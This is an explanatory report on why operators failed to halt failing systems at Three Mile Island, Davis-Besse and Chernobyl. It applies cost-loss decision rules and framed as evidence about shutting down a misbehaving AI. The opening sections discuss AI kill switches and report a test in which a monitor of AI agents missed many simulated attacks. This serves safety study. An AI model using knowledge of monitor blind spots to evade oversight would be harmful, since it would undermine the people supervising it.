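# Industrial accidents where operators failed to halt a failing system in time, and what they predict about switching off a misbehaving AI

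## What has to go right for a failing system to be stopped

In many well-investigated industrial accidents, operators had warnings that a system was failing and a way to shut it down, but they did so too late or not at all. Examples include the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the rupture of an Enbridge oil pipeline in 2010 and the runaway trading program at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Airline crews face a smaller version of the same choice when an approach to the runway goes outside the rules and they must decide whether to abandon the landing. All of these are stopping decisions, which are choices about whether to halt, abort or not start a system that may be failing. The stopping delay is the time from the first usable warning to a stop that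 takes effect.

The subject has a new use because people often answer worries about dangerous AI by saying that somebody could switch it off. President Trump said we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Officials at the British Foreign Office asked a visitor they had invited in to discuss AI whether they could just unplug it if it got too dangerous, and the visitor wrote up the answer in an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*

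It is often physically possible to switch off a misbehaving AI. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build, since you can unplug a cable, but that doing the same on a global scale would be close to impossible. It is less certain that someone would decide to pull the cable in time. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to make that decision, possibly before they had all the information. Vermeer also thought the incentives ran against using a kill switch, even where building one was easy. The accidents are evidence about whether people act in time, because in each of them somebody had a switch of some kind.

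### The five steps of a stop

For a stop to happen in time, five things have to go right:

1. A signal appears that something is wrong.
2. Someone reads the signal correctly.
3. Someone has stop authority, meaning the recognised right to halt the system without asking anyone else.
4. That person acts.
5. The action works.

This report takes each case below through these steps to find where the stop failed. The chain is less reliable than it looks because the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

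Warning signals can fail to appear. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built 40 simulated attacks to test the monitor that watches its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to Scribner, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

More often in the industrial cases, operators have plenty of signals but have trouble interpreting them. An alarm is ambiguous when it fits both a harmless explanation and a dangerous one. For example, a low pressure reading could mean a bad gauge or a leak. Operators tend to have seen many bad gauges, so they may assume the harmless explanation.

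Someone needs clear authority to stop a failing system. *Can't we just unplug it?* questions who the "we" is, and notes that once other people depend on a system, each of them has some reason to resist a shutdown. Even a person with clear authority may hesitate, so some organisations write a stop rule that sets out in advance when someone must halt the system. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

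The last step can fail for physical reasons. A powerful AI system runs across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Some industrial processes also continue for a while after the operator has done everything right.

Engineers can also install a protection system, which automatically stops or limits a process when a reading passes a set value. Nobody then has to interpret the reading, have the authority to act or find the courage to do so, as long as people leave the system switched on.

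This list resembles one from nuclear safety. A team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research on human cognition and sorted what plant operators do into five functions: detecting, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. People perform all five, so the list does not cover cases where the operator does everything right but the equipment fails to stop.

### When stopping is worth the cost

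Suppose an alarm has sounded. Stopping costs C whether or not the alarm is real: lost output, a missed deadline, the work of starting up again. Carrying on costs nothing if the alarm is false and L if it is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, carrying on has an expected cost of pL, and stopping is cheaper whenever pL is bigger than C. So the rule is:

stop when p > C/L

Weather forecasters have long used this rule to work out when a warning is worth acting on. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

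The probability of danger that justifies a warning can be surprisingly low. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he followed that policy perfectly, up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false, but the villagers in the story gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

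Industrial faults are much rarer than wolves, which pushes the numbers further. Take a plant where a serious fault is present on 1 day in 10,000. Its alarm catches 90% of faults and sounds falsely on 1% of healthy days, which is a decent alarm. Over a million days of running:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 90 days | 10 days |
| No fault | 9,999 days | 989,901 days |

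The alarm sounds on 10,089 days and there is a real fault on 90 of them, so p is about 0.9%. If the loss from an unchecked fault is a thousand times the cost of a stop, the threshold C/L is 0.1%, and p is about nine times higher. Stopping at every alarm costs 10,089 C over the million days, while ignoring every alarm costs 90 L, or 90,000 C. The operators should therefore stop every time, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false.

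The alarm in this example works properly. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014) that the share of alarms that are real depends on how common faults are as well as on the equipment, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the fault it detects is rare. Some real systems also produce this large a share of false alarms. An air traffic system in West Africa issued 315 warnings of possible collisions over 11 months, and the experts who reviewed them for *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) judged 313 to be false, though in this case technical faults were partly responsible.

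### Why experience teaches operators to carry on

Over ten years of daily running, an operator will hear the plant's alarm about 37 times, and there is a 72% chance that every one of those alarms is false. An operator who stops the plant each time will most likely have made 37 shutdowns that prevented no accident. A colleague who ignores every alarm will probably get through the same ten years with no accident and much higher output. If all the alarms were false, an operator who uses that record to estimate the chance that an alarm is real will put it at zero. On average, it takes 112 alarms, or about thirty years, for a real one to occur.

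Experiments suggest that people learn from their own record in roughly this way. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a set of gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Half of the students read the odds. The other half clicked buttons to sample the outcomes, for as long as they liked, before choosing which gamble to play for money. One choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. Only 36% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled it.

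Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times per problem, and in 78% of cases the rare outcome turned up less often than its true odds implied. Students who had seen too few of the rare bad outcomes chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen their fair share or more. The students were playing for cents, and plant operators also get training and manuals that describe the odds. But the rarest outcome in the experiment had a one-in-40 chance of coming up on each draw. An operator waiting for a one-in-112 alarm that sounds every three months has a far worse sample to learn from.

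Manzey and colleagues tested how people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. When only 10% of alarms were real, participants ended up responding to about 16% of them. Ignoring a mostly false alarm was sensible, because participants lost the same number of points for missing a real alarm as for responding to a false one. The experiment still shows how readily people settle into ignoring alarms when doing so is to their advantage, as it is on most days in a real plant.

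Production pressure, the pressure to keep to schedules and maintain output and revenue, makes this worse. The cost of stopping is immediate, and the people who ordered the stop have to explain it. The loss from continuing is only a possibility, and much of it may fall on others, such as customers or people living downstream. An operator who counts only their employer's losses is using a smaller L, and will calculate a higher threshold even if the arithmetic is correct.

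What people count as a warning also changes gradually. In her study of the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from the expected as normal because no disaster has followed. In the calculation, each uneventful day lowers people's estimate of p, even when they were merely lucky.

False alarms don't always lead operators to ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 collision warnings and found that 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Often they had started to respond before the alert sounded. This is probably in large part because controllers can watch the traffic themselves. When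 Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against other data, their tendency to ignore alarms fell dramatically. Explaining false alarms helps too. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) advises that a single false alarm usually does no harm to later responses if the public understands why it happened, but that warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time. So the operators most at risk of learning to ignore alarms are those who hear many false ones, get no explanation, and have no other way to check them.

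### Where the calculation breaks down

The C/L rule treats each alarm as a separate decision, but false alarms affect how people respond to later ones. If a crew stops the plant 37 times unnecessarily, managers may start overruling them or take away their right to stop it. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the weather version of the problem by assuming that people comply less as warnings become less reliable. With a C/L of 1% and an audience only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rose to about 30%, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. That only worked when confident forecasts were fairly common. For rare events and audiences less tolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because the near-certain warnings those audiences would obey were very rare. Waiting until everyone will believe the alarm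 is therefore a poor plan for rare accidents.

Shutting down a reactor, a power grid or software that hospitals rely on can also do damage, and the expected harm belongs in C, which raises the threshold. The threshold also rises if the stop may not work. If pressing the button prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles. In the worked example, it goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, still well below 0.9%, so the button would have to be much less reliable than that to change the answer.

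Delay is harder to handle, because the operator's choice is usually between stopping now and checking first, rather than between stopping and carrying on for good. Suppose a check would show for certain whether the alarm is real, and waiting for it adds damage D if it is. Stopping now costs C. Checking first has an expected cost of p(C + D), where p is the probability that the alarm is real, because the operator then stops only if it is. Checking is better as long as D is smaller than C(1 − p)/p, which in the worked example is about 111 C, or 11% of the full loss. A quick look at a second gauge adds far less damage than that, but a check that lets a fifth of the disaster happen takes too long.

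Checks in real control rooms are often inconclusive, and operators seldom know how fast the damage is growing. An operator who is still unsure after the first check has to choose again between stopping the system and checking further, and may well choose to check again. A long delay can therefore consist entirely of checks that each looked reasonable when they began.

How much checking a system allows depends partly on its design. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties that matter here. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot easily see or understand at the time. It produces ambiguous alarms, which call for patient diagnosis. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack to pause the process or recover from a mistake,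 so operators need to stop the system fast. When a system has both properties, operators need time to diagnose the problem but also need to act quickly. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are unavoidable however hard people try to prevent them, though other researchers dispute this.

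## Three Mile Island, 1979: alarms that supported the wrong explanation

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but a valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. During that time, the operators turned down the emergency pumps that would have replaced the lost water. They could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a second valve from the control room. About half the core melted. Little radiation reached the public, but the reactor, which had been in commercial service for three months, never ran again.

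President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its own inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. The times below come from the Kemeny Commission's final report.

### Why a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. In a scram, or rapid shutdown, control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the splitting stops almost at once. But the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive, and they keep giving off heat as they decay. Nobody can switch this decay heat off. A standard approximation for a reactor that has run for T seconds at power P₀ gives the decay heat t seconds after shutdown as:

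P(t) ≈ 0.066 P₀ [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

The Three Mile Island reactor was producing about 2,700 megawatts of heat when the accident began. Assuming it had run at that level for three months, the formula gives about 170 megawatts one second after the scram, 27 megawatts after an hour and 11 megawatts after a day. At 27 megawatts, the heat can boil away more than a tonne of water a minute. A scram cuts a reactor's heat by more than nine-tenths, but pumped water has to remove the rest for days.

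The water that cools the core circulates under high pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 600°F. It passes its heat to a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the high-pressure circuit, holds water with steam above it, and the steam keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to release steam. If that valve sticks open, operators can close a block valve on the same pipe.

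### From the first fault to the closed valve

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | The feedwater pumps stop, and the turbine shuts down |
| 3 seconds later | Pressure in the reactor circuit rises and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor scrams automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 4:02 | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute |
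| About 4:05 | Operators stop one emergency pump and turn the other down to a trickle |
| 4:08 | An operator finds that valves on the backup feedwater lines are closed, and opens them |
| 4:15 | The tank that collects water from the relief valve overfills, and its safety disc bursts |
| 5:14 | Operators stop two of the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| 5:41 | They stop the other two |
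| 6:22 | They close the block valve |

The coolant pumps were shaking because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam, but that mixture was still cooling the core. Once the last pumps stopped, the steam and water separated, the water level dropped below the top of the fuel, and the fuel began to overheat and break up.

The protection systems had worked well until the fifth minute. They stopped the chain reaction and then started replacing the lost water, even though nobody in the control room knew there was a leak. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps on.

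### What the operators could see

The crew had plenty of signals and the authority to close the block valve without asking anyone. They left it open because they wrongly thought that the relief valve had shut and that the reactor circuit held too much water.

One reason was a control panel light that the utility had installed after the relief valve stuck open during an incident a year earlier. The light came on when the control system sent power to open the valve, and went out when the power went off. On 28 March the light went out, which meant only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

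The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators more seriously. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they assumed that if the pressurizer held plenty of water, the rest of the circuit was full. That is a good assumption while all the water below is liquid. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water flowed up towards it. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed the level there rising, even though the reactor was losing water. Liquid rises up the neck of a shaken soda bottle in a similar way when you open it, even as the bottle loses its contents.

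Other readings pointed to the leak, but each had a harmless explanation. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and the plant's emergency procedure treated anything above 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew were used to readings close to that limit. The relief valve had also opened briefly at the start of the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the pipe was still cooling down from that.

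More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A printer recorded each alarm in turn, but it fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. The gauges for the overflowing tank were on the back of the main panel, out of the operators' sight.

Psychologists call it fixation when people hold on to a first diagnosis and fit later evidence to it. The crew noticed that the water level was high while the pressure was low, a combination their training had not led them to expect. They spent two hours trying to make sense of it, but they kept looking for explanations in which the valve was shut.

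### Why they turned down the emergency pumps

Operators learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition they called "going solid". Without the pressurizer's cushion of steam, the circuit has nothing to absorb changes in volume, so a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure. This is good advice in normal running, but with the level climbing and the emergency pumps adding a thousand gallons a minute, an operator who followed it would turn the pumps down.

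Mike Derivan was a shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he writes that trainees who broke the rules on controlling these pumps failed their certification exam. He argues that Babcock & Wilcox taught the right response to a leak low in the circuit, which makes level and pressure fall together, but did not understand what happens when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer.

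Leaving the pumps on would have done little harm. In the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, commissioner Patrick Haggerty asked Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, what could have gone wrong if the operators had left them on. Kelly replied that the system would have filled and pushed water out through the relief valves, which would have kept cooling the core. Haggerty suggested that this was nothing of real consequence, and Kelly agreed.

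Under the C/L rule, even a slight chance of a leak was a reason to leave the pumps running, because C was very small and L was the whole reactor. But the operators had learned to fear a full pressurizer so much that they acted as if C were large.

### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Derivan had faced almost the same accident eighteen months earlier. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost its feedwater while running at less than 10% power. The relief valve stuck open. The emergency pumps came on automatically, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the pumps. Derivan writes that none of the five licensed operators involved objected. According to an NRC summary, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

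About 20 minutes after the reactor shut down, the crew worked out that the valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The fuel was undamaged.

This is the closest the accident's history comes to a controlled comparison. Both crews were trained by the same manufacturer, saw the same misleading rise in water level, and made the same first mistake of cutting back the pumps. Their training can explain that mistake, but not why one crew found the leak in 20 minutes and the other took more than two hours.

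The crew at Three Mile Island may have had a harder task because they also had to deal with the closed valves on the backup feedwater lines and had grown used to a hot pipe below the relief valve. The Davis-Besse crew may also simply have been luckier. An editor's introduction to Derivan's article mentions his "ah-ha moment" but does not explain what prompted it. Kelly, who investigated for the manufacturer, told the President's Commission that a burst disc on the overflow tank, the temperature of the discharge pipe and conditions in the reactor building could all have helped the crew recognise the leak, but he did not know which they had used. His job was to establish the sequence of events, and he thought it more important to find out when they had closed the valve than why. The manufacturer's investigation therefore did not record how the crew had recognised the leak, information that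 other operators could have used.

Low power also gave the Davis-Besse crew much more room for error. The reactor was new and its fuel had seen little use, so the fuel contained few radioactive fragments and gave off little decay heat. Bert Dunn, who managed the manufacturer's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978) that the same event at full power in a reactor with well-used fuel would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

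Derivan says that even after the Davis-Besse crew found the leak and understood why the level was so high, the high reading and their training made them reluctant to turn the pumps back up. They did so only when the level dropped again, about half an hour later.

### The warnings that stayed at the manufacturer

Kelly described the Davis-Besse event to about thirty colleagues. Dunn told him afterwards that cutting back the pumps would have damaged the core under some conditions. After a second event involving the pumps at the same plant in October, Kelly went to see the company's instructors. They assured him that they taught operators to check the pressurizer level, the pressure and the coolant temperature before stopping the pumps. None of them could explain why the Davis-Besse crew had not done so.

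On 1 November 1977 Kelly sent a memo to seven people, including Dunn and the head of training. He proposed guidelines for operators and asked for their thoughts. None of the seven replied, and he did not follow up. Babcock & Wilcox had a formal system for reporting possible safety problems to management, but Kelly did not use it. He told the President's Commission that the instructors had reassured him, that he was not sure there was a safety problem, and that people such as Dunn were better qualified to judge.

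The only reply came from Frank Walters, who was not on the list and worked in the department that dealt with customers. He wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given their training. He added that he assumed, as operators were taught, that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. Kelly had just investigated a leak in which they moved in opposite directions, so Walters had identified the fault in the training. Kelly thought Walters had misunderstood the question, and he took the problem to Dunn instead of asking the instructors about the contradiction.

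Dunn was much more direct. In his memo of 9 February 1978, to the company's manager of licensing, Dunn called the matter very serious and proposed a stop rule for the emergency pumps. Operators should turn them off only in one of two situations:

- The low-pressure pumps have taken over, are delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps can, and have been stable for ten minutes.
- Pressure is back to normal, at 2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch, and the water leaving the reactor is no hotter than normal.

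An operator can apply Dunn's rule without knowing whether there is a leak. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started because pressure had dropped to about 1,600 psi, and it was still falling when the operators cut them back. The rule would have required them to leave the pumps on.

In a second memo that month, Dunn reported that he had agreed on revised wording with the customer service department. Kelly read it and thought the matter was settled. But the department still worried that operators following the rule would fill the pressurizer completely. In August its manager, Donald Hallman, wrote to Kelly's unit manager, Bruce Karrasch, asking him to resolve the question. Nobody had sent new instructions to the plants by March 1979, more than a year after Dunn's first memo.

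Each of these people could reasonably think that someone else was handling the problem, and nobody was responsible for checking that the warning had reached a control room. Operators did not hear about the event any other way either. The NRC filed its summary under "Valve malfunctions", and the Kemeny Commission later criticised the agency for publishing an account that did not mention that operators had interrupted the cooling. Operators at other plants could read about a faulty valve without learning that they might make the same mistake. Derivan recalls watching the television news on the weekend after the accident and wondering why the crew at Three Mile Island didn't know.

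### Who closed the valve

Accounts differ on why the operators closed the block valve. The usual one credits Brian Mehler, a supervisor from the incoming shift, who arrived at about six o'clock, looked at the readings and suggested closing it. It is a popular example of a newcomer seeing what a tired crew has missed. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that they closed the valve at the suggestion of an incoming supervisor, but also that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the plant, remembered asking on a conference call at about that time whether the valve was shut.

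An earlier newcomer, senior plant engineer George Kunder, had arrived before five o'clock. He too saw a high level with low pressure and found it very unusual, but he did not identify the leak. Coming to the problem fresh probably helped Mehler at 6:22, but it had not been enough for Kunder an hour and a half earlier.

Frederick's second explanation suggests another way to end a fixation. Closing the block valve was quick, easy and reversible, so the crew could have tried it as a test in the first few minutes, without being confident that the relief valve was open. If the pressure had then started to recover, they would have known that it was. Instead they treated closing the block valve as something to do after they had found the cause.

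Closing the valve stopped the leak and raised the pressure, but decay heat continued to damage the core. The crew still did not realise how much water they had lost, and they waited almost another hour before restoring strong emergency cooling. If the burst disc at 4:15 counts as the first usable warning, the stopping delay was 2 hours and 7 minutes for closing the leak and about 3 hours for restoring strong cooling.

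### Operator error or bad training?

The Kemeny Commission called the operators' actions the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and the failure to learn from earlier events. Other investigators mostly agreed that several causes had combined. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, though most had not seemed important under its approach to safety. Perrow used Three Mile Island as his main example of an accident that was bound to happen.

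Derivan thinks the commission put too little blame on the manufacturer. About a dozen operators at two plants made the same mistake, all thinking they were doing the right thing, so he doubts they were disobeying their training. He compares them to drivers trained on a simulator that rewards steering the wrong way on ice. He suspects that investigators avoided naming the manufacturer's ignorance as the root cause because a lawsuit was coming and because naming it would have raised doubts about other reactors. He cites no documents to support this, and he has a personal interest, since he was in charge when his crew cut back the pumps.

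The evidence about what operators learned is mixed. Kelly told the President's Commission that after the accident he had reviewed the simulator procedures and spoken again to the instructors, who described routine drills in which level and pressure moved in different directions. Walters had described the training quite differently in 1977, and the commission found that the simulator could not reproduce the combination of rising level and falling pressure that the crew had faced. Bruce Babbitt, a commissioner and the governor of Arizona, told Kelly that his account of the instructors' original reassurance sounded too pat. The behaviour of the two crews fits Walters's version better.

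Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had already worked out that a high pressurizer level did not prove that the core was covered. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, received his analysis in 1978. After his and Dunn's warnings, the company had much less excuse than the operators.

Bad training and procedures convincingly explain what the crew did in the fifth minute of the accident. They explain less well why the mistake continued for the next two hours, when the discharge pipe was hot and a written procedure treated that as a sign of an open valve. But the control room was poorly laid out and the crew had worked with a leaking valve for months, which made the mistake easier to keep making.

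### What changed afterwards

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors not to turn off the emergency pumps until either the low-pressure pumps had taken over or the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. This instruction was very close to the rule Dunn had proposed fourteen months earlier.

The agency then required all plants to rewrite their emergency procedures. The old procedures were based on events, so operators had to identify the accident before they could find the right instructions. This didn't help a crew that had misidentified the accident. The new procedures were based on symptoms. They told operators to keep the core covered, the coolant below its boiling point and heat flowing out of the reactor, and explained what to do if any of these conditions failed, whatever the cause. The crew could keep the reactor safe while they looked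 for the fault. Such procedures still depend on accurate readings, so plants also added displays that compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point.

Operators at all plants with pressurized-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island, could now check whether the relief valve was really closed by using an acoustic monitor that detects flow in the discharge pipe. The NRC's *Issue 125* describes this monitor. That document concerns another loss of feedwater, at Davis-Besse in June 1985, after which the agency was still considering whether plants needed more protection against the valve failing.

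Utilities also reviewed their control rooms to make important gauges and alarms easier to find, and later had to train operators on simulators that matched their own plant. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, partly to share lessons among plants. The NRC required each shift to have a technical adviser with an engineering background who could assess an accident without operating the controls. This gave every crew someone whose job was to question the first diagnosis, so they did not have to wait for the next shift to do it.

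## Chernobyl, 1986: protections switched off for a test, and a shutdown that added power

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The operators had pressed the emergency shutdown (scram) button, and within ten seconds the reactor's fuel channels were bursting. Unlike the scram at Three Mile Island, which worked before the damage began, this one briefly added power to an already unstable reactor and probably set off the explosion. Two workers died that night and another 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

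In August 1986, Soviet experts presented their account of the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisory group relied on that account in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, and blamed the operators for breaking rules and switching off safety systems. The group revised that verdict in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, after learning that some of the rules had never existed and that the reactor's designers had known about a dangerous fault in the control rods. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg and is the source of the times and readings below.

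### Why the night shift ran the test

A reactor that loses its outside power supply still needs pumps to carry away its heat. Chernobyl had diesel generators to run the pumps, but they took time to start. The designers proposed to power the pumps in the meantime with the turbine, which can still generate some electricity as it slows down after its steam supply stops.

The plant should have checked that this worked before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, but did not. In a 1982 trial at Unit 3, the current had dropped too soon, and further trials in 1984 and 1985 were inconclusive. The next chance to test it came on 25 April 1986, when Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance.

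At 14:00 that day, with the reactor at half power, the crew disconnected the emergency cooling system as the test plan required. The electricity grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test and keep supplying power. The crew did not resume the shutdown until 23:10, so the test fell to the shift that started at midnight.

### What made the reactor unstable

A chain reaction runs steadily when each neutron leads, on average, to exactly one neutron in the next generation. If that average is k, engineers define reactivity as:

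ρ = (k − 1)/k

Power rises when the reactivity ρ is positive and falls when it is negative. Most neutrons emerge the moment an atom splits, but a small fraction β, around half a percent, emerge from the fragments seconds or even a minute later. While ρ is positive but smaller than β, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough to control. Once ρ exceeds β, power can multiply many times within a second.

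In Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, graphite slowed the neutrons so that they could split more atoms, while the cooling water mostly just absorbed neutrons. When some of the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons and reactivity rose. This is called the void effect because engineers call steam bubbles voids. At Three Mile Island, water slowed the neutrons, so losing water weakened the chain reaction. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, replacing all the water with steam raised reactivity by 4 to 5 times β. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would instead shut the reactor down.

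Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which works against the void effect. The fuel effect was stronger at full power, but INSAG-1 had already noted that the void effect was stronger below about 20% of full power. In that range, any rise in power made more steam, which raised the power further.

Low power brought a second problem, xenon poisoning. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, the iodine made earlier keeps decaying into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. The xenon builds up for hours and lowers the power further, and operators compensate by pulling out control rods.

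The rods still in the core form a reserve, which engineers count in equivalent fully inserted rods. The normal minimum was 26. If the reserve fell to 15, the operating procedures required the crew to shut the reactor down immediately. This rule was hard to follow because the control desk had no gauge for the reserve. A computer about 50 metres away calculated it, and a full cycle of measurements took 10 to 15 minutes. The procedures also described the reserve as a means of keeping power even across a very large core, and did not mention that the reactor's ability to shut down depended on it.

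### From half power to the button

The reserve had dropped to 13.2 rods on the morning of 25 April. It recovered to 26 during the long wait at half power, then fell again when the crew resumed the shutdown.

At 00:28, when the reactor was producing about 500 megawatts of heat, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and power fell to about 30 megawatts. In 1986 the advisory group attributed the drop to operator error. Shteynberg's commission could not establish the cause, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, told the group that the control system had not worked properly.

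The crew pulled out more rods to counteract the xenon, and by about 01:00 they had the power steady at 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, and full power was 3,200. They then switched on two more cooling pumps, as planned, bringing the total to eight. Calculations after the accident put the reserve at only 6 to 8 rods by this point, but the crew did not have that figure.

At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. The four pumps running on the turbine's electricity slowed, and the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15% over about 35 seconds. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5, and the control rods started to move down. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. At 01:23:49 another alarm indicated a burst fuel channel. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks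 and that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

### How the rods added power

Most of the control rods had a graphite section hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. The graphite kept water out of the space left by a withdrawn rod, so that withdrawing the rod would raise power more. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-tall core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

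When that rod moved down, the absorbing part entered at the top, but the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core. The rods travelled at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to clear the bottom 1.25 metres, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

A rod already well into the core had little or no water left to push out, so it began cutting power at once. The effect of the shutdown button therefore depended on the size of the reserve. Later calculations showed that a scram cut reactivity strongly with a reserve of 30 rods, removed less than β in its first six seconds with 15, and added reactivity for the first eight seconds with 7. On the night of the test, xenon had also collected in the middle of the core, and the top and bottom were behaving almost like separate reactors.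 The scram reduced power at the top and raised it at the bottom.

The rods may not have been the whole cause. Three Soviet computer models of the scram produced power surges of roughly 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level, but none reproduced the alarms that came after three seconds. The institute that designed the reactor argued that the rod effect was too weak to destroy the fuel and something else, such as trouble with the pumps, must have contributed. The institute was defending its own design, and Shteynberg's commission pointed out that in four years nobody had published proof of another trigger. The advisory group concluded in INSAG-7 that the rods were probably a decisive factor.

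The C/L rule from the first section needs another term to cover this case. Suppose there is a probability q that stopping will itself cause the loss L. Stopping then has an expected cost of C + qL, compared with pL for carrying on, so the rule becomes:

stop when p > C/L + q

In most systems q is small enough for operators to ignore, though it exists outside reactors too. In 2012, a fix made the software failure at Knight Capital worse. At Chernobyl, q was close to zero in normal operation but rose as the crew withdrew the control rods, and nobody had told them it could change.

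### What the designers knew

Engineers had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK project, warned in a letter that a scram after a reduction to half power might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The institute's proposals included redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely.

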